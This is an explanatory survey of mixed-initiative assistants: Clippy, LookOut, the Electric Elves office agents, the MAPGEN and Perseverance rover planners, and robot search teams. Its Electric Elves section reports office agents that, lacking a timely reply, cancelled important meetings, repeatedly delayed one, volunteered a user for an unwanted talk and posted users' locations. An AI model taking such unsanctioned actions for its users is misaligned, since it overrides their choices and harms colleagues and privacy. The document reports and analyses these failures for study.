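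Steven Sinofsky, who led the design of Office 97, gives the product team's account in Hardcore Software's _042. Clippy, The F*cking Clown_. Office had so many commands that people depended on a colleague who had mastered it, and his team wanted to build that colleague's expertise into the software. Many users asked for features that Office already had. In his view, "the mistake" was to trigger the Assistant when someone typed "Dear" and a name in a new document and then pressed return. The Assistant then displayed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter. Anyone who accepted its help got a very complicated series of options, most of which went unused.

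Horvitz and Sinofsky disagree about the Bayesian approach. Sinofsky wrote that it "proved inadequate at the time" because Office offered too many possible commands at any given moment. He was hurt when Horvitz later told an interviewer that the trouble came from using the approach too little.

The 1998 paper supports Horvitz's account of what shipped, and the offer to help with a letter fits his description of simple rules. But this doesn't show that the full version of Lumiere would have succeeded. The prototype covered about 40 problems in one program, and Horvitz and colleagues reported no test of whether its unrequested advice helped people more than it disturbed them.

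### Why people disliked the paperclip

Complaints began within months. Users quoted by Salon called the Assistant "obnoxious" and "too cutesy". One said that people who press the help button are already irritated, and that a winking cartoon made it worse. Sinofsky replied that newsgroup posts were a poor sample and that feedback was overwhelmingly positive. Horvitz called the Assistant a first pass that was quite limited by research standards.

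Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher on how people relate to computers, thought Clippy's problem was its manners. Microsoft asked him in 1998 to show that Clippy could be improved. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, Nass complains that it offered help with a letter after every "Dear", however often the user had refused. It repeated the same unhelpful answer when someone rephrased a question, and it never learned a user's name or preferences. Lumiere's designers had anticipated the first fault by holding back an offer the user had just ignored.

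Timing was only part of the explanation. Luke Swartz interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for a student thesis, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*. His *Why People Hate the Paperclip* reports that people's reactions also depended on how the software labelled an assistant, whether the assistant appeared as a character and whether it followed social etiquette.

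Nass's solution left the quality of the help unchanged. His version asked "Was that helpful?" If the user clicked "no", the paperclip acted angry, opened an email to Microsoft's support manager and urged the user to make the complaint harsher. Nass reported that all 25 people who tried it loved it. A short demonstration cannot show whether they would still have liked it after months of use, but it does show that people can like an assistant more without it being more useful. A designer who sets utilities according to how pleased users seem may therefore build an assistant that users like but that does not help them.

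Microsoft (2001) turned the Office Assistant off by default in Office XP, saying the software had become so easy to use that nobody needed it. Users could still turn the Assistant on, so it was again up to them to start the interaction.

### Where the numbers come from

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could change. They could also directly set the two thresholds for asking and acting. Horvitz pointed out that a threshold chosen this way still implies a judgement about harms and benefits. In the simple choice between acting and waiting, someone who sets the threshold at 90% is treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a missed chance to help. Few people would describe their preference that way, but they can move a slider until the interruptions feel about right.

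Later projects at Microsoft tried to measure how disruptive interruptions were. *BusyBody* describes a system that occasionally asked users during a training phase how interruptible they felt. The system then used their computer activity, meetings, location, the time of day and whether a conversation was going on to predict how disruptive an interruption would be. The work in *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* put dollar values on incoming items so that the software could compare the benefit of knowing about each one with the cost of the interruption. Dollar values make this comparison easy to calculate, but its accuracy depends on the judgements used to set them.

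Errors in p can do more harm than slightly wrong utilities. LookOut's first training set contained equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant messages, which is unlikely to match a real inbox. Suppose only a tenth of a user's messages concern scheduling, and the classifier gives one of them a p of 80%. Because the training set was balanced, the classifier started from even odds, so 80% means the evidence in the text favours scheduling by 4 to 1. In this inbox the starting odds are 1 to 9, so the same evidence should bring them to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

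With the utilities used above, LookOut would open the calendar when it should only ask. Retraining on the user's own mail, the only adjustment Horvitz described, could correct this if the new examples kept the real proportion of scheduling messages.

Even a correct p doesn't indicate why the assistant is uncertain or whether the user could resolve the uncertainty. *Vision* (2026) argues that an assistant should consider both. In its example, a home assistant adjusts the lights by itself when it has often observed what the user prefers in that situation, but only suggests the change when the situation is new.

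In LookOut, p, the probability that the user wants to schedule something, might be 50% because the message is vague or because this user schedules about half of all such invitations. Asking might work equally well in both cases, but only in the second would the answer reflect a stable habit that LookOut could learn more about by observing the user further. Horvitz's framework can handle such differences if the utility of asking varies with the source of the doubt, but then the two thresholds for p are no longer enough to decide whether to act, ask or stay silent.

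### One decision at a time

Horvitz's rule treats each message separately. At a p of 30%, the example utilities give 0.73 for asking and 0.72 for waiting, so LookOut should ask. If the estimate is correct, seven out of ten such questions will be unwanted, for an average gain of only 0.01. If accumulated annoyance lowers the utility of an unwanted question even slightly, from 0.7 to 0.68, asking is worth 0.716 and LookOut should wait.

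A designer could lower that utility after each refusal, and doing so would have made the paperclip less annoying. But the system also learns about the user from each answer, which is a reason to ask more in the first weeks and less later. A rule that compares only immediate outcomes leaves out both effects.

Stepping in may also change whether people want the assistant at all. In two experiments with written scenarios, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) found that unrequested help made people less willing to use such help later. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) accordingly extends the calculation to include long-term outcomes that users endorse, the burden of answering questions, the difficulty of undoing mistakes and the loss of privacy. These additions make the calculation more complete, but they also give designers more numbers to estimate.

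Ferreira calls mixed-initiative research the closest earlier work on when to interrupt, and builds on its approach to timing. In his view, this research solves the problem for a single possible service or notification within a limited interaction. He extends the approach to assistants with a standing assignment across many sessions, to a wider range of behaviour, and to questions of authority and consent.

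LookOut already asked questions, postponed its offers and showed a week of the calendar when it couldn't identify a specific hour, so the wider range of behaviour is less of a departure than Ferreira suggests. He also imagines an assistant that overhears its user promise a colleague a report by Friday. It finds that Friday is full, sets aside time earlier in the week, drafts an outline and waits for a break in the conversation before mentioning this. This longer assignment is a real difference, because LookOut could offer to put a deadline in the calendar but had no continuing goal of helping the user meet it.

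Ferreira reports no experiments. He leaves the method for valuing each option to whoever builds the system, so his theory still leaves open the question of where the utilities come from.

A more serious gap is that the rule ignores whether the assistant has permission to act. In Ferreira's example, the assistant may draft the report but may not send it without confirmation, no matter how likely the user is to agree. *Proactive Service Agents* likewise argues that a lack of permission must not simply be weighed against the benefit of acting, because a large enough benefit would then outweigh it. If LookOut had been able to accept invitations by itself, Horvitz's rule would have made it do so whenever p was high enough, even if the user had never allowed it. LookOut avoided the problem by leaving the user to save each appointment.

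## Electric Elves: office agents that hand decisions back to people

When a user ignored LookOut's question, the program could withdraw, because nobody else was waiting for the answer. In an office, one person's silence can hold up a whole meeting. Researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute learned this after they began using a system they called Electric Elves for their own daily work in June 2000. *Electric Elves: What Went Wrong and Why* (Tambe, Bowring and colleagues, 2008) reports that almost a dozen personal agents, each representing one person, ran continuously for seven months.

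*Electric Elves* (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, 2002) describes the agents, each named Friday after Robinson Crusoe's servant. Friday tracked its user through their calendar, their computer activity, infrared signals inside the building and a GPS receiver outside it, and posted their location on a web page. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday sent a message to their phone or handheld computer asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let it go ahead without them. It then passed the answer on to the other attendees.

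The agents also held auctions to choose who would present at the weekly research meeting. Each user's Friday agent submitted a bid showing whether that user was able and willing to present. An auctioneer agent then picked the presenter, unless the human team leader stepped in. The agents ordered lunch as well, so often that the owner of a local Subway talked of having to market to computers.

Friday took the task initiative whenever it moved a meeting by itself. When it asked its user instead, it gave them authority over that one decision. Researchers call this a transfer of control.

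### Why asking once and waiting failed

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes how the first version of Friday learned from its users. For each decision, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees (sets of branching rules), one to predict what the user would choose and the other to determine whether to ask.

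Early tests were promising, but when its rules required Friday to ask the user, it waited indefinitely for an answer. Meanwhile, the other attendees waited in the meeting room and got no news. People who are running late are often away from their desks, and users replied more slowly there, taking about an hour on average to answer a question on a handheld computer, compared with about five minutes on their workstation.

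The researchers then set a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday acted on its own prediction. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock it produced some dramatic failures:

| What a Friday did | Why |
|---|---|
| Cancelled Tambe's meeting with the division director | It had generalised too far from its training examples. |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The time limit forced Pynadath's agent to choose, and it chose wrongly. |
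| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It correctly applied a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else. |
| Volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give | It had generalised from a few examples, and the time limit made it act on the result. |

The time limit kept colleagues from waiting indefinitely by returning the decision to the agent, even when its rules had told it not to decide alone. After five minutes without a reply, Friday usually had little new information. Scerri and colleagues thought decision trees might eventually have learned to handle all these cases, but only with a very large amount of training data.

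### Planning what to do if nobody answers

Their remedy was a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence of steps that ends as soon as someone makes the decision. The agent can give a person or another agent control for a limited time, then take it back or pass it to someone else. It can also change its arrangements with the team, for instance by postponing the meeting.

Scerri and colleagues write H for giving the decision to the human user, A for the agent deciding, and D for a change such as a postponement. The failed time limit was H(5)A, in which the agent asks, waits up to five minutes, then decides. Under HDA, the agent asks, postpones the meeting if there is no answer, and decides only if the user still has not replied. Postponing inconveniences the other attendees, but they can do something else instead of waiting in a meeting room.

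Horvitz's rule for LookOut compared acting, asking and staying silent at a single moment. Scerri and colleagues compare whole sequences, using four quantities:

- the expected quality of each party's decision, which depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm a mistake would do
- the probability that each party will answer at a given moment
- the cost to the team of having no decision by a given time
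- the cost of a postponement and the time it gains

For a strategy of asking the user and taking the decision back at time T, the expected utility is:

EU(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Q(user) − W(t)] dt + S(T) × [Q(agent) − W(T)]

Q is the quality of a decision, which this version treats as constant. P(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, W(t) is the total harm from delay up to t, and S(T) is the probability that the user is still silent at T. The integral covers every time before T at which the user might answer. The rest of the formula covers the case in which the agent has to decide.

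### A simplified example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the user's decision is worth 10 and the agent's is worth 6. The user answers at a rate of 0.1 per minute, so the average wait is ten minutes. After t minutes, the team is losing 0.02t per minute to the delay, for a total loss of 0.01t².

While the user is silent, each further minute brings roughly a 10% chance of an answer that would improve the decision by 4, so waiting gains 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 per minute on average. At minute 5, the harm from delay is only 0.1 per minute, so the agent should keep waiting. At minute 20 the harm reaches 0.4 per minute, and after that it exceeds the gain, so the agent should decide at minute 20.

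Differentiating the formula gives the same result:

dEU/dT = S(T) × [0.1 × (10 − 6) − 0.02T]

This is positive before minute 20 and negative afterwards. The expected utilities of four strategies are:

| Strategy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Decide immediately | 6.00 |
| Ask, then decide after 5 minutes | 7.39 |
| Ask, then decide after 20 minutes | 8.27 |
| Ask and wait indefinitely | 8.00 |

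If the user answered half as often, waiting would gain 0.2 per minute and the agent should decide at minute 10. So the agent should wait less time for someone who is hard to reach, although a designer might be tempted to make it wait longer.

The agent could postpone the meeting by 15 minutes instead of deciding at minute 20. The penalty per minute of delay would then fall back to its level at minute 5, and the agent could wait until minute 35 for an answer. With these numbers, the extra time is worth about 1.45, so the agent should postpone if the penalty for inconveniencing the others is less than that.

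Asking first and deciding later makes sense because the cost of each minute of delay is rising. If delay cost a steady 0.3 per minute, the gain from waiting would always exceed the cost, and the agent should never take the decision back. At a steady 0.5 per minute, it should never have asked. Scerri and colleagues proved more generally that if the cost per minute does not rise and the chance of an answer stays the same, an agent that was right to ask should leave the decision with the user.

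They also showed that no single strategy is best in every situation. Postponing, for example, helps most when the chance of an answer is moderate, because a user who replies quickly doesn't need the extra time and one who hardly ever replies is unlikely to use it.

### Choosing a strategy as the situation changes

A plan made for someone at their desk may be wrong once they leave the building, so Scerri and colleagues used a Markov decision process, a model of choices whose results are partly random. It consists of a set of possible situations (states), the actions available in each, the probabilities of what happens next, and rewards or penalties.

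The state for a meeting includes the user's location, any answer they have given, who controls the decision, and the original and current meeting times. Because the researchers divided time very finely, each meeting had 2,800 states.

Value iteration, a standard method, finds the best action in each state. It starts by giving each state a value based only on its immediate reward. For each action available in a state, it then adds the action's immediate reward or penalty to the average value of the states that might follow, weighted by their probabilities. The best total becomes the state's new value. The method repeats this for all states until the values settle, so that earlier choices take later consequences into account. The result is a policy, which specifies what to do in every state.

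In an example from Chalupsky and colleagues, the user has not arrived five minutes before a meeting, so Friday asks what to do. If the user is still missing at the starting time, Friday waits. Five minutes later, it delays the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again. A reply or a change in the user's location at any point puts Friday in a different state, which may call for a different action.

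The penalties reflect the effects on other people. The penalty for moving a meeting rises with the number of attendees, and making them wait carries a separate penalty. There is also a penalty for interrupting Friday's user, which is higher for a message to a phone than for a window on a workstation. Because the method looks ahead, it chooses one long delay over many short ones. The designers also effectively banned a fourth postponement of the same meeting.

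### Letting users forbid actions

During the deployment, some users wanted guarantees about what their agents would do, so Scerri and colleagues gave them a tool for forbidding or requiring certain actions or situations. Some users forbade their agents to move meetings to lunchtime. A user who always answered their agent when in the office could forbid it to decide alone if they were there at meeting time.

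The software first obeyed the prohibitions and ruled out any action that might lead to a forbidden situation later. It also satisfied as many requirements as it could before choosing the policy with the highest expected utility.

This partly fills the gap in Horvitz's rule about permission. Friday could not override a prohibition, however large the expected benefit. But it could still do anything its user had not thought to forbid, even if the user had never agreed to it. The users together supplied only ten different constraints. Scerri and colleagues applied all ten to one meeting model, which eliminated 1,180 of its 2,760 states but left most of the decisions to the calculation.

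### What the deployment showed

Scerri and colleagues report that after the new method replaced the decision trees, the agents never repeated the serious mistakes in the table of failures. Most of the remaining errors were minor, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. Group members also sent each other very few emails about delayed meetings.

Scerri and colleagues report that the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months, while Chalupsky and colleagues give a total of 1,128. In the larger count, 285 meetings were rescheduled, 230 automatically and 55 by hand. The agents did much of the rescheduling, but these figures do not measure how often they were right to do it.

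Chalupsky and colleagues also list eight auctions for presenters. The agents settled six, and people intervened in the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a visitor. One auction closed after only four of the nine users had bid. In another, the winner's bid showed that he was willing to present but not capable of it.

The auctions did not need the full method because the circumstances hardly changed from one to the next. Scerri and colleagues replaced the general program with three lines of code that waited for the human leader and then decided. In a test on records of three auctions, the two versions closed the auctions at similar times, leaving 25% and 26% of the available time in one, 14% and 20% in another, and 29% and 23% in the third.

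For meetings, the best strategy depended on where the user was. Scerri and colleagues calculated these expected utilities for a small meeting in which the user plays an active part:

| User's location | Decide immediately | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Outside the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |

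The enormous losses from waiting come from an assumption that the penalty for delay grows exponentially, which the researchers chose partly because it simplified the mathematics. In the simplified example, where the penalty grows more slowly, waiting indefinitely scores 8.00, close to the best result of 8.27. The time colleagues wasted waiting in meeting rooms is therefore better evidence against indefinite waiting than these figures.

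Scerri and colleagues also tested whether longer strategies were needed outside their own office. They generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers with different response rates and decision quality. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When delay did very little harm, the agent usually did best to give the decision to the most capable party and wait. When delay did a lot of harm, it usually did best to give that party a brief chance and then decide itself. The longest strategies were useful between these extremes.

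The deployment had no control group, and the researchers did not measure how much time the agents saved. The users, who included Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, belonged to the research group that built the system. They knew what the agents were supposed to do and had more reason than most office workers to put up with mistakes. The trial shows that such agents could run for months without another disaster, but it is weak evidence that an ordinary office would want them.

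### When the agent misjudges what people mind

The method can prevent a mistake only if the model assigns it a realistic penalty. A high penalty for wrongly cancelling a meeting makes Friday ask before it cancels one with the director. When Friday is too unsure to volunteer its user for a presentation, it can give the user more time to answer. But if the designers underestimate how much the user would mind a mistake, the method will calculate the wrong time to act.

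Suppose the agent's decision in the simplified example is really worth −2, rather than the estimated 6, because the user would strongly object to it. Waiting then gains 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 per minute, and the agent should wait until minute 60. Because it uses the wrong estimate, it decides at minute 20, when there is a 14% chance that the user has not answered. Looking further ahead would not help, since the error is in the estimate.

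Scerri and colleagues tested how sensitive Friday's policies were to such estimates. Small changes around the values they used made little difference. At other values, some small changes altered the policies sharply, especially changes in the estimated value of holding a meeting without the user. Friday asked most often when the penalty for postponing was moderate. When the penalty was low, Friday could postpone without much risk, and when it was very high, Friday could safely rule out postponing.

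The reward function had no term for some of the users' concerns. Users felt they had less privacy because their agents monitored them and continually posted their locations on the web. Colleagues no longer had to hunt for people, but the loss of privacy fell on the person whose location was posted. Users also worried about the security of the credit card numbers that the agents used to order lunch.

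The agents also changed people's habits. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. Colleagues probably welcomed the punctuality, and it would look like a success if judged by the number of delayed meetings, but users were changing their behavior to suit software that was meant to adapt to them.

In their retrospective, Tambe and colleagues drew lessons about adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms in offices. The AI Incident Database lists the project as *Incident 44* because the assistants violated their users' privacy and the norms of the office, and a better time limit would not have solved either problem.

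Scerri and colleagues also left out how decisions affect each other. Friday treated each decision separately, but a user who receives several questions at once is less likely to answer any of them promptly. Each agent also didn't take into account what other agents were about to do. If a colleague's Friday was likely to delay a meeting anyway, the user's own Friday could have waited instead of asking.

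More recent research found that colleagues can disagree about how an office agent should behave even when it is useful. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (2026) describes an agent used in live workplaces, where people readily gave it administrative tasks and relied on it to keep track of changing projects. But they had no shared understanding of what the agent was, how it should behave or where it stood in the hierarchy, so each person had to work this out alone. The same behaviour built rapport with some people and immediately alienated others. The study recommends a code of conduct for teams that include an agent, a defined place for the agent in the organisation, and controls that let each team adjust the agent's behaviour.

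A single penalty for interrupting or delaying people cannot capture such differences. In *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), participants imagined agents that would stand in for managers, and agreed that no one level of autonomy would suit every team. One wanted the agent to handle only "reminders", not "decisions". The study recommends letting managers adjust these agents to fit their teams. The people who report to those managers would still have to live with settings they hadn't chosen, much as other attendees had to live with delays caused by a user's Friday.

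## MAPGEN: planning the Mars rovers' days with an automated planner

Staff used MAPGEN (Mixed-initiative Activity Plan GENerator) to plan the days of Spirit and Opportunity, the two rovers that NASA landed on Mars in January 2004. MAPGEN always had a trained operator at the screen, unlike a Friday agent, which sometimes had to decide because its user did not answer. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, by Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, describes how staff used the planner and where it fell short.

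Each rover needed a new plan every sol, or Martian day, which is about 40 minutes longer than a day on Earth. Staff wanted to wait for the latest data from the rover but still had to send its commands on time. This left 19.5 hours for the whole process, from studying the data to checking the commands, and building the activity plan was only one step.

Scientists made their requests with only a rough idea of what the rover would have the energy and time to do. The mission encouraged them to ask for too much, so that no energy or time would be wasted. The operator, called the Tactical Activity Planner, then had to fit in as many requests as possible without breaking the flight rules, one of which forbade moving the arm while the rover was driving. Scientists and mission specialists criticised the resulting plan at an approval meeting before anyone turned it into commands.

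On earlier missions, staff planned by hand and used software mainly to simulate plans and find broken rules. In *MAPGEN*, Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues describe a new tool that combines an existing plan editor, which could detect problems but not help fix them, with a program that reasons about constraints.

### From requests to a plan

The scientists supplied the activities they wanted, their priorities, and "daily constraints" that made the data useful, such as taking atmospheric measurements at least 30 minutes apart. Requests not yet in the plan stayed in a list called the hopper.

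When the operator asked MAPGEN to plan some activities, it added any supporting activities they needed and searched for times that satisfied all the rules. A full search could take too long, so MAPGEN limited the effort it spent on each activity according to its priority. If an activity exceeded that limit, MAPGEN left it out. MAPGEN could therefore miss a plan that would have worked, but the operator got control back quickly.

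### Many possible schedules, one on the screen

Suppose, in an invented example, that the operator has three activities to plan:

- The rover measures the haze in the sky for 30 minutes, starting no earlier than 10:00.
- A camera on the arm takes close-up images for 90 minutes. It must start after the haze measurement ends, but no more than an hour after.
- The rover drives for an hour and must stop by 15:00.

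If h and c are the starting times of the haze measurement and the close-ups, the rule connecting them is 30 ≤ c − h ≤ 90, in minutes. The flight rule about the arm is harder to handle because either the close-ups or the drive can come first, as long as one finishes before the other starts. MAPGEN has to choose an order. If it puts the close-ups first, the rule becomes d − c ≥ 90, where d is the drive's starting time.

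All the rules now limit either a time or the gap between two times, and a standard algorithm can quickly find the range of possible starting times. The drive must start by 14:00, so the close-ups must start by 12:30 and the haze measurement by 12:00. Working forwards from 10:00 gives the earliest times:

| Activity | Possible start | Start on the screen | Start after the operator's change |
|---|---|---|---|
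| Haze measurement | 10:00–12:00 | 10:00 | 10:30 |
| Close-up images | 10:30–12:30 | 11:00 | 12:00 |
| Drive | 12:00–14:00 | 13:00 | 13:30 |

MAPGEN keeps a range of possible times for each activity but displays a single schedule. Each time in a range belongs to at least one valid schedule, but choosing a time for one activity narrows the ranges of the others.

The operator now drags the close-ups to 12:00 to get better light. If the haze measurement stayed at 10:00, it would end too long before the close-ups, so MAPGEN moves it to 10:30, the nearest time that works. It also moves the drive to 13:30. If the operator had chosen 11:30 for the close-ups, MAPGEN would not have moved either of the other activities. MAPGEN would not let the operator drag the close-ups past 12:30.

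Like TRIPS, MAPGEN tried to keep changes to a plan small. It compared possible schedules with a reference schedule, which it updated as the plan developed. The reference schedule did not have to obey the rules, so an operator could sketch a rough timetable and ask for a valid plan close to it.

If the operator then drags the drive back to 12:00, the close-ups move to 10:30 and the haze measurement to 10:00. The drive cannot go any earlier, even though the flight rule would allow it to come first, because MAPGEN has chosen the other order. For such cases, the developers added a "super-move", which suspends these choices until the operator has finished moving the activity.

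### Why staff rarely used full automation

The "plan all" command had the software build the whole plan. The resulting plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but Bresina and colleagues report that staff rarely used the command.

The operator had to defend the plan at the approval meeting and sign off on it, but plans made this way were hard to explain because they had no intuitive structure. They also did not reflect any of the scientists' preferences that were missing from the software's rules and priorities, such as which observations the scientists would least mind cutting.

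Staff more often selected a few requests and had MAPGEN add those to the existing plan. Doing this repeatedly produced a plan similar to the fully automatic one, but they could understand and adjust each addition. They also had a complete plan ready at almost any time. For finer control, they could pick one activity and an approximate time, and MAPGEN would look for a valid plan with the activity as close to that time as possible.

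This supports Shneiderman's 1997 point that people need to understand what software has done if they are to take responsibility for it. The operators still relied on the automated planner throughout, but gave it smaller pieces of work, so this is not evidence against automation.

The operator also kept most of the initiative. MAPGEN enforced the rules automatically and could block a move, but it planned only when told to and did not request the operator's help. This would not count as mixed initiative by Jiang and Arkin's standard, which requires that each party be able to seize the lead. Bresina and colleagues use the term because the person and the software built the plan together.

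### Refusals that nobody could follow

The developers' clearest lesson was that MAPGEN needed to give better explanations, especially when it could not do something. Suppose the scientists in the example also want a three-hour measurement with the arm. It cannot overlap with the close-ups or the drive, and the three activities would take five and a half hours in total, but only five are available. In such a small plan, the operator would see the problem immediately.

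In a real plan, a conflict could involve hundreds of constraints. MAPGEN could list a minimal set of constraints that contradicted each other, but the list often included ordering choices the software had made earlier, some of them between small steps inside larger activities. Operators found these lists useful when editing constraints, but while a plan was being built, only the developers used them, to look for bugs.

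Bresina and colleagues found that combining steps the operator already knew about typically made the lists about ten times shorter. A summary could also be puzzling, so they wanted operators to be able to expand any part of it. Bresina and Morris later developed automatic recommendations as well as explanations in *Explanations and Recommendations for Temporal Inconsistencies* (2006).

MAPGEN also had no good way to represent preferences. A scientist could require a reading between 10:00 and 15:00 but could not add that noon would be best. Operators could get closer to what the scientists wanted by tightening and relaxing the constraints, but this took too long. The operators also wanted to freeze part of a plan, break a rule temporarily while rearranging activities, and ask what they would have to remove to make room for a longer drive. The developers had designed a way to switch rules off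 and on again but never got the chance to build it.

### How much it helped, and why it worked

SpaceNews, citing MAPGEN's developers, reported that mission staff estimated the tool increased the amount of science by 20 to 40%. This is weak evidence for a gain of that size, because the estimate rests on the staff's judgement and came through the people who built the tool. Bresina and colleagues report neither a comparison of staff planning the same sols with and without MAPGEN nor a measurement of the planning time it saved.

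MAPGEN's continued use is better evidence that it was worth having. Bresina and Morris (2007) report in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* that staff were still planning with it after more than two years, and that lessons from it influenced the planning system for the next rover mission, the Mars Science Laboratory. But this does not show how much of the benefit came from automatic planning and how much from an editor that kept the rules satisfied while people moved activities around.

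Several conditions helped. NASA had already written down the flight rules, so the software could check whether a plan was valid. The operators were trained and knew enough about the mission to judge whether a valid plan was also a good one. Mistakes could still be caught at the approval meeting or in later checks, before the rover did anything.

Electric Elves had none of these advantages when an agent decided whether to cancel a meeting. It had no explicit rules for which meetings mattered most, and its decisions affected colleagues immediately. MAPGEN also lacked knowledge about preferences, but the operator and the people at the planning meeting could supply it in time. Its success is therefore a good guide for work such as scheduling a factory or a telescope, where the rules are explicit and someone can review the plan. It is a weaker guide for helping casual users, who may not notice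 that a valid schedule is a poor one.

### Perseverance: the rover adjusts the schedule

Software aboard NASA's later rover Perseverance, which landed in February 2021, makes some of its scheduling decisions. For more than two years after the landing, staff on Earth fixed the time of every activity in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). Since 5 October 2023, a program called On Board Planner has adjusted the times to conditions on Mars.

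The old method wasted time because staff could not predict exactly how long an activity would take or how cold the rover would be. Chien (2025), in *Trusted AI on Mars*, explains that staff usually overestimated and added a margin, which left the rover idle when activities finished early. With the new planner, a rover that is warmer than expected can start heating an instrument later, and it can start the observation early if the instrument is ready ahead of time.

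Staff still choose the activities. According to 2025 slides from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), staff also set limits on battery charge and data, and mark activities as mandatory or optional. Within those limits, the rover decides when to start each activity, when to heat its mechanisms and when to sleep. It revises the schedule every hour while awake, and whenever an activity fails or finishes early or late.

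In 2004, an operator on Earth decided which of the excess requests to drop. Perseverance's staff can instead mark some requests as optional and let the rover carry them out if it has enough energy left. Requesting approval from Earth each time would be impractical because the rover is too far away for real-time control.

Because a small delay may lead to a different schedule, people also have to check that the limits will keep any schedule acceptable, instead of checking one exact timetable. For example, if imaging could run late and delay a drive past its latest start time, staff can set a cut-off for the images.

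*Rollout of the Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) describes how the team adopted the system in steps. The team first ran three short trials on Mars, and more than 150 staff completed training before the change. By 25 September 2025, the system had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols. According to Chien, staff had gone back to the old method only for solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars.

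Chien also reports an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, in which the rover completed 96% of the optional activities, adding about 7.7% to the other activities. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) cites a paper that put the gain in science productivity at more than 10%. Neither figure is comparable with the 20 to 40% for MAPGEN, because MAPGEN helped people make plans on Earth. On 19 November 2026, NASA (2026) announced that the rover's team was investigating a technical issue.

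Planning a drive is a separate job, normally done by human drivers who study the terrain and mark waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) describes two drives in December 2025 for which Anthropic's Claude models did this work instead, using orbital images and slope data. Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 variables.

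Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. The models chose the waypoints, but the engineers decided whether to send them, and the rover still compared possible paths as it drove. The announcement does not compare the routes with ones human drivers would have chosen, so the drives show that the method can work but not whether it plans better routes than people do.

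## Robot teams: who may change how much the robots decide

A large staff sets Perseverance's limits before each plan begins. One person supervising many robots cannot prepare as carefully for each one, and may need to give them more or less freedom while they work. In *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, Hardin and Goodrich (2009) tested whether the robots, the supervisor or both should be able to make that change.

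### Two hundred robots and five missing people

Participants supervised 200 robots in a simulated wilderness search and had ten minutes to find five missing people. Ten items from each missing person's backpack lay near that person, and hundreds of irrelevant objects were scattered across the map. Whatever the robots found went into a queue, and the participant pressed "keep" or "reject" for each item.

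The robots had three levels of responsibility. At the high level, they chose their own search areas and swept them 30 metres apart. At the medium level, they searched a small area around a backpack item, 6 metres apart, until the participant confirmed that they had found the person. At the low level, they swept an area the participant assigned and then waited for instructions.

Hardin and Goodrich compared three arrangements:

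| Arrangement | Who may change the level | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive autonomy | Only the robots | The robots start at the high level. When the participant keeps a backpack item, some of them switch to the medium level and search around it. The participant only sorts items. |
| Adjustable autonomy | Only the participant | The participant sets the level from a menu, draws search areas and assigns robots to them. |
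| Mixed initiative | Both | The robots start at the high level and return to it whenever possible. They close in on a backpack item by themselves, but the participant can also assign them to an area. |

Their "adjustable autonomy" is the narrower of the term's two senses, and excludes agents like Friday.

In the mixed arrangement, the robots could start something new without permission and the participant could override them, with no negotiation. For example, if the participant keeps a picture of a water bottle from a backpack, robots immediately start a close search around the bottle. If the participant assigns them to another area, they go immediately, and after sweeping it they choose the next area themselves. In Ferguson and Allen's model of joint commitments, by contrast, one side has to propose a change and wait for the other to accept it.

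The robots also depended on the participant when only the robots could change their level of autonomy, because they closed in on an item only after the participant had kept it. The participant could not give them orders but still supplied the information that redirected them.

### What sharing the decision achieved

In the first experiment, 12 people completed 48 trials with either 200 or 400 irrelevant objects on the map. When only the participant could change the level, the average time an item waited for the participant to sort it rose from 926 steps of simulator time with 200 objects to 1,726 with 400. When both could change it, the average wait rose from 511 to 2,059. Neither the number of objects nor who could change the level significantly affected how many missing people the participants found.

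Hardin and Goodrich then made the search harder. They slowed the robots down and halved their chance of noticing an object, from 50% to 25% in a wide sweep and from 90% to 45% in a close one. They acknowledged that this was less realistic, but it made human guidance more important. Eighteen people completed 72 trials, some with a map that shaded the likely areas. One of the five shaded areas was misleading. The results were:

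| | Only the robots | Only the participant | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of success | Lowest | Second | About 57% |
| Missing people found | Fewest | Joint most | Joint most |
| Share of the map covered | Almost 90% | Under 55% | 63% |
| Time the robots spent idle | None | 18% | None |
| Average time to sort an item (simulator steps) | 163 | 923 | 550 |

The probability of success is a standard measure in search and rescue. It is the chance that an area contains the missing person multiplied by the chance that the searchers there would notice them. If these chances are 40% and 50%, for example, the probability of success is 20%.

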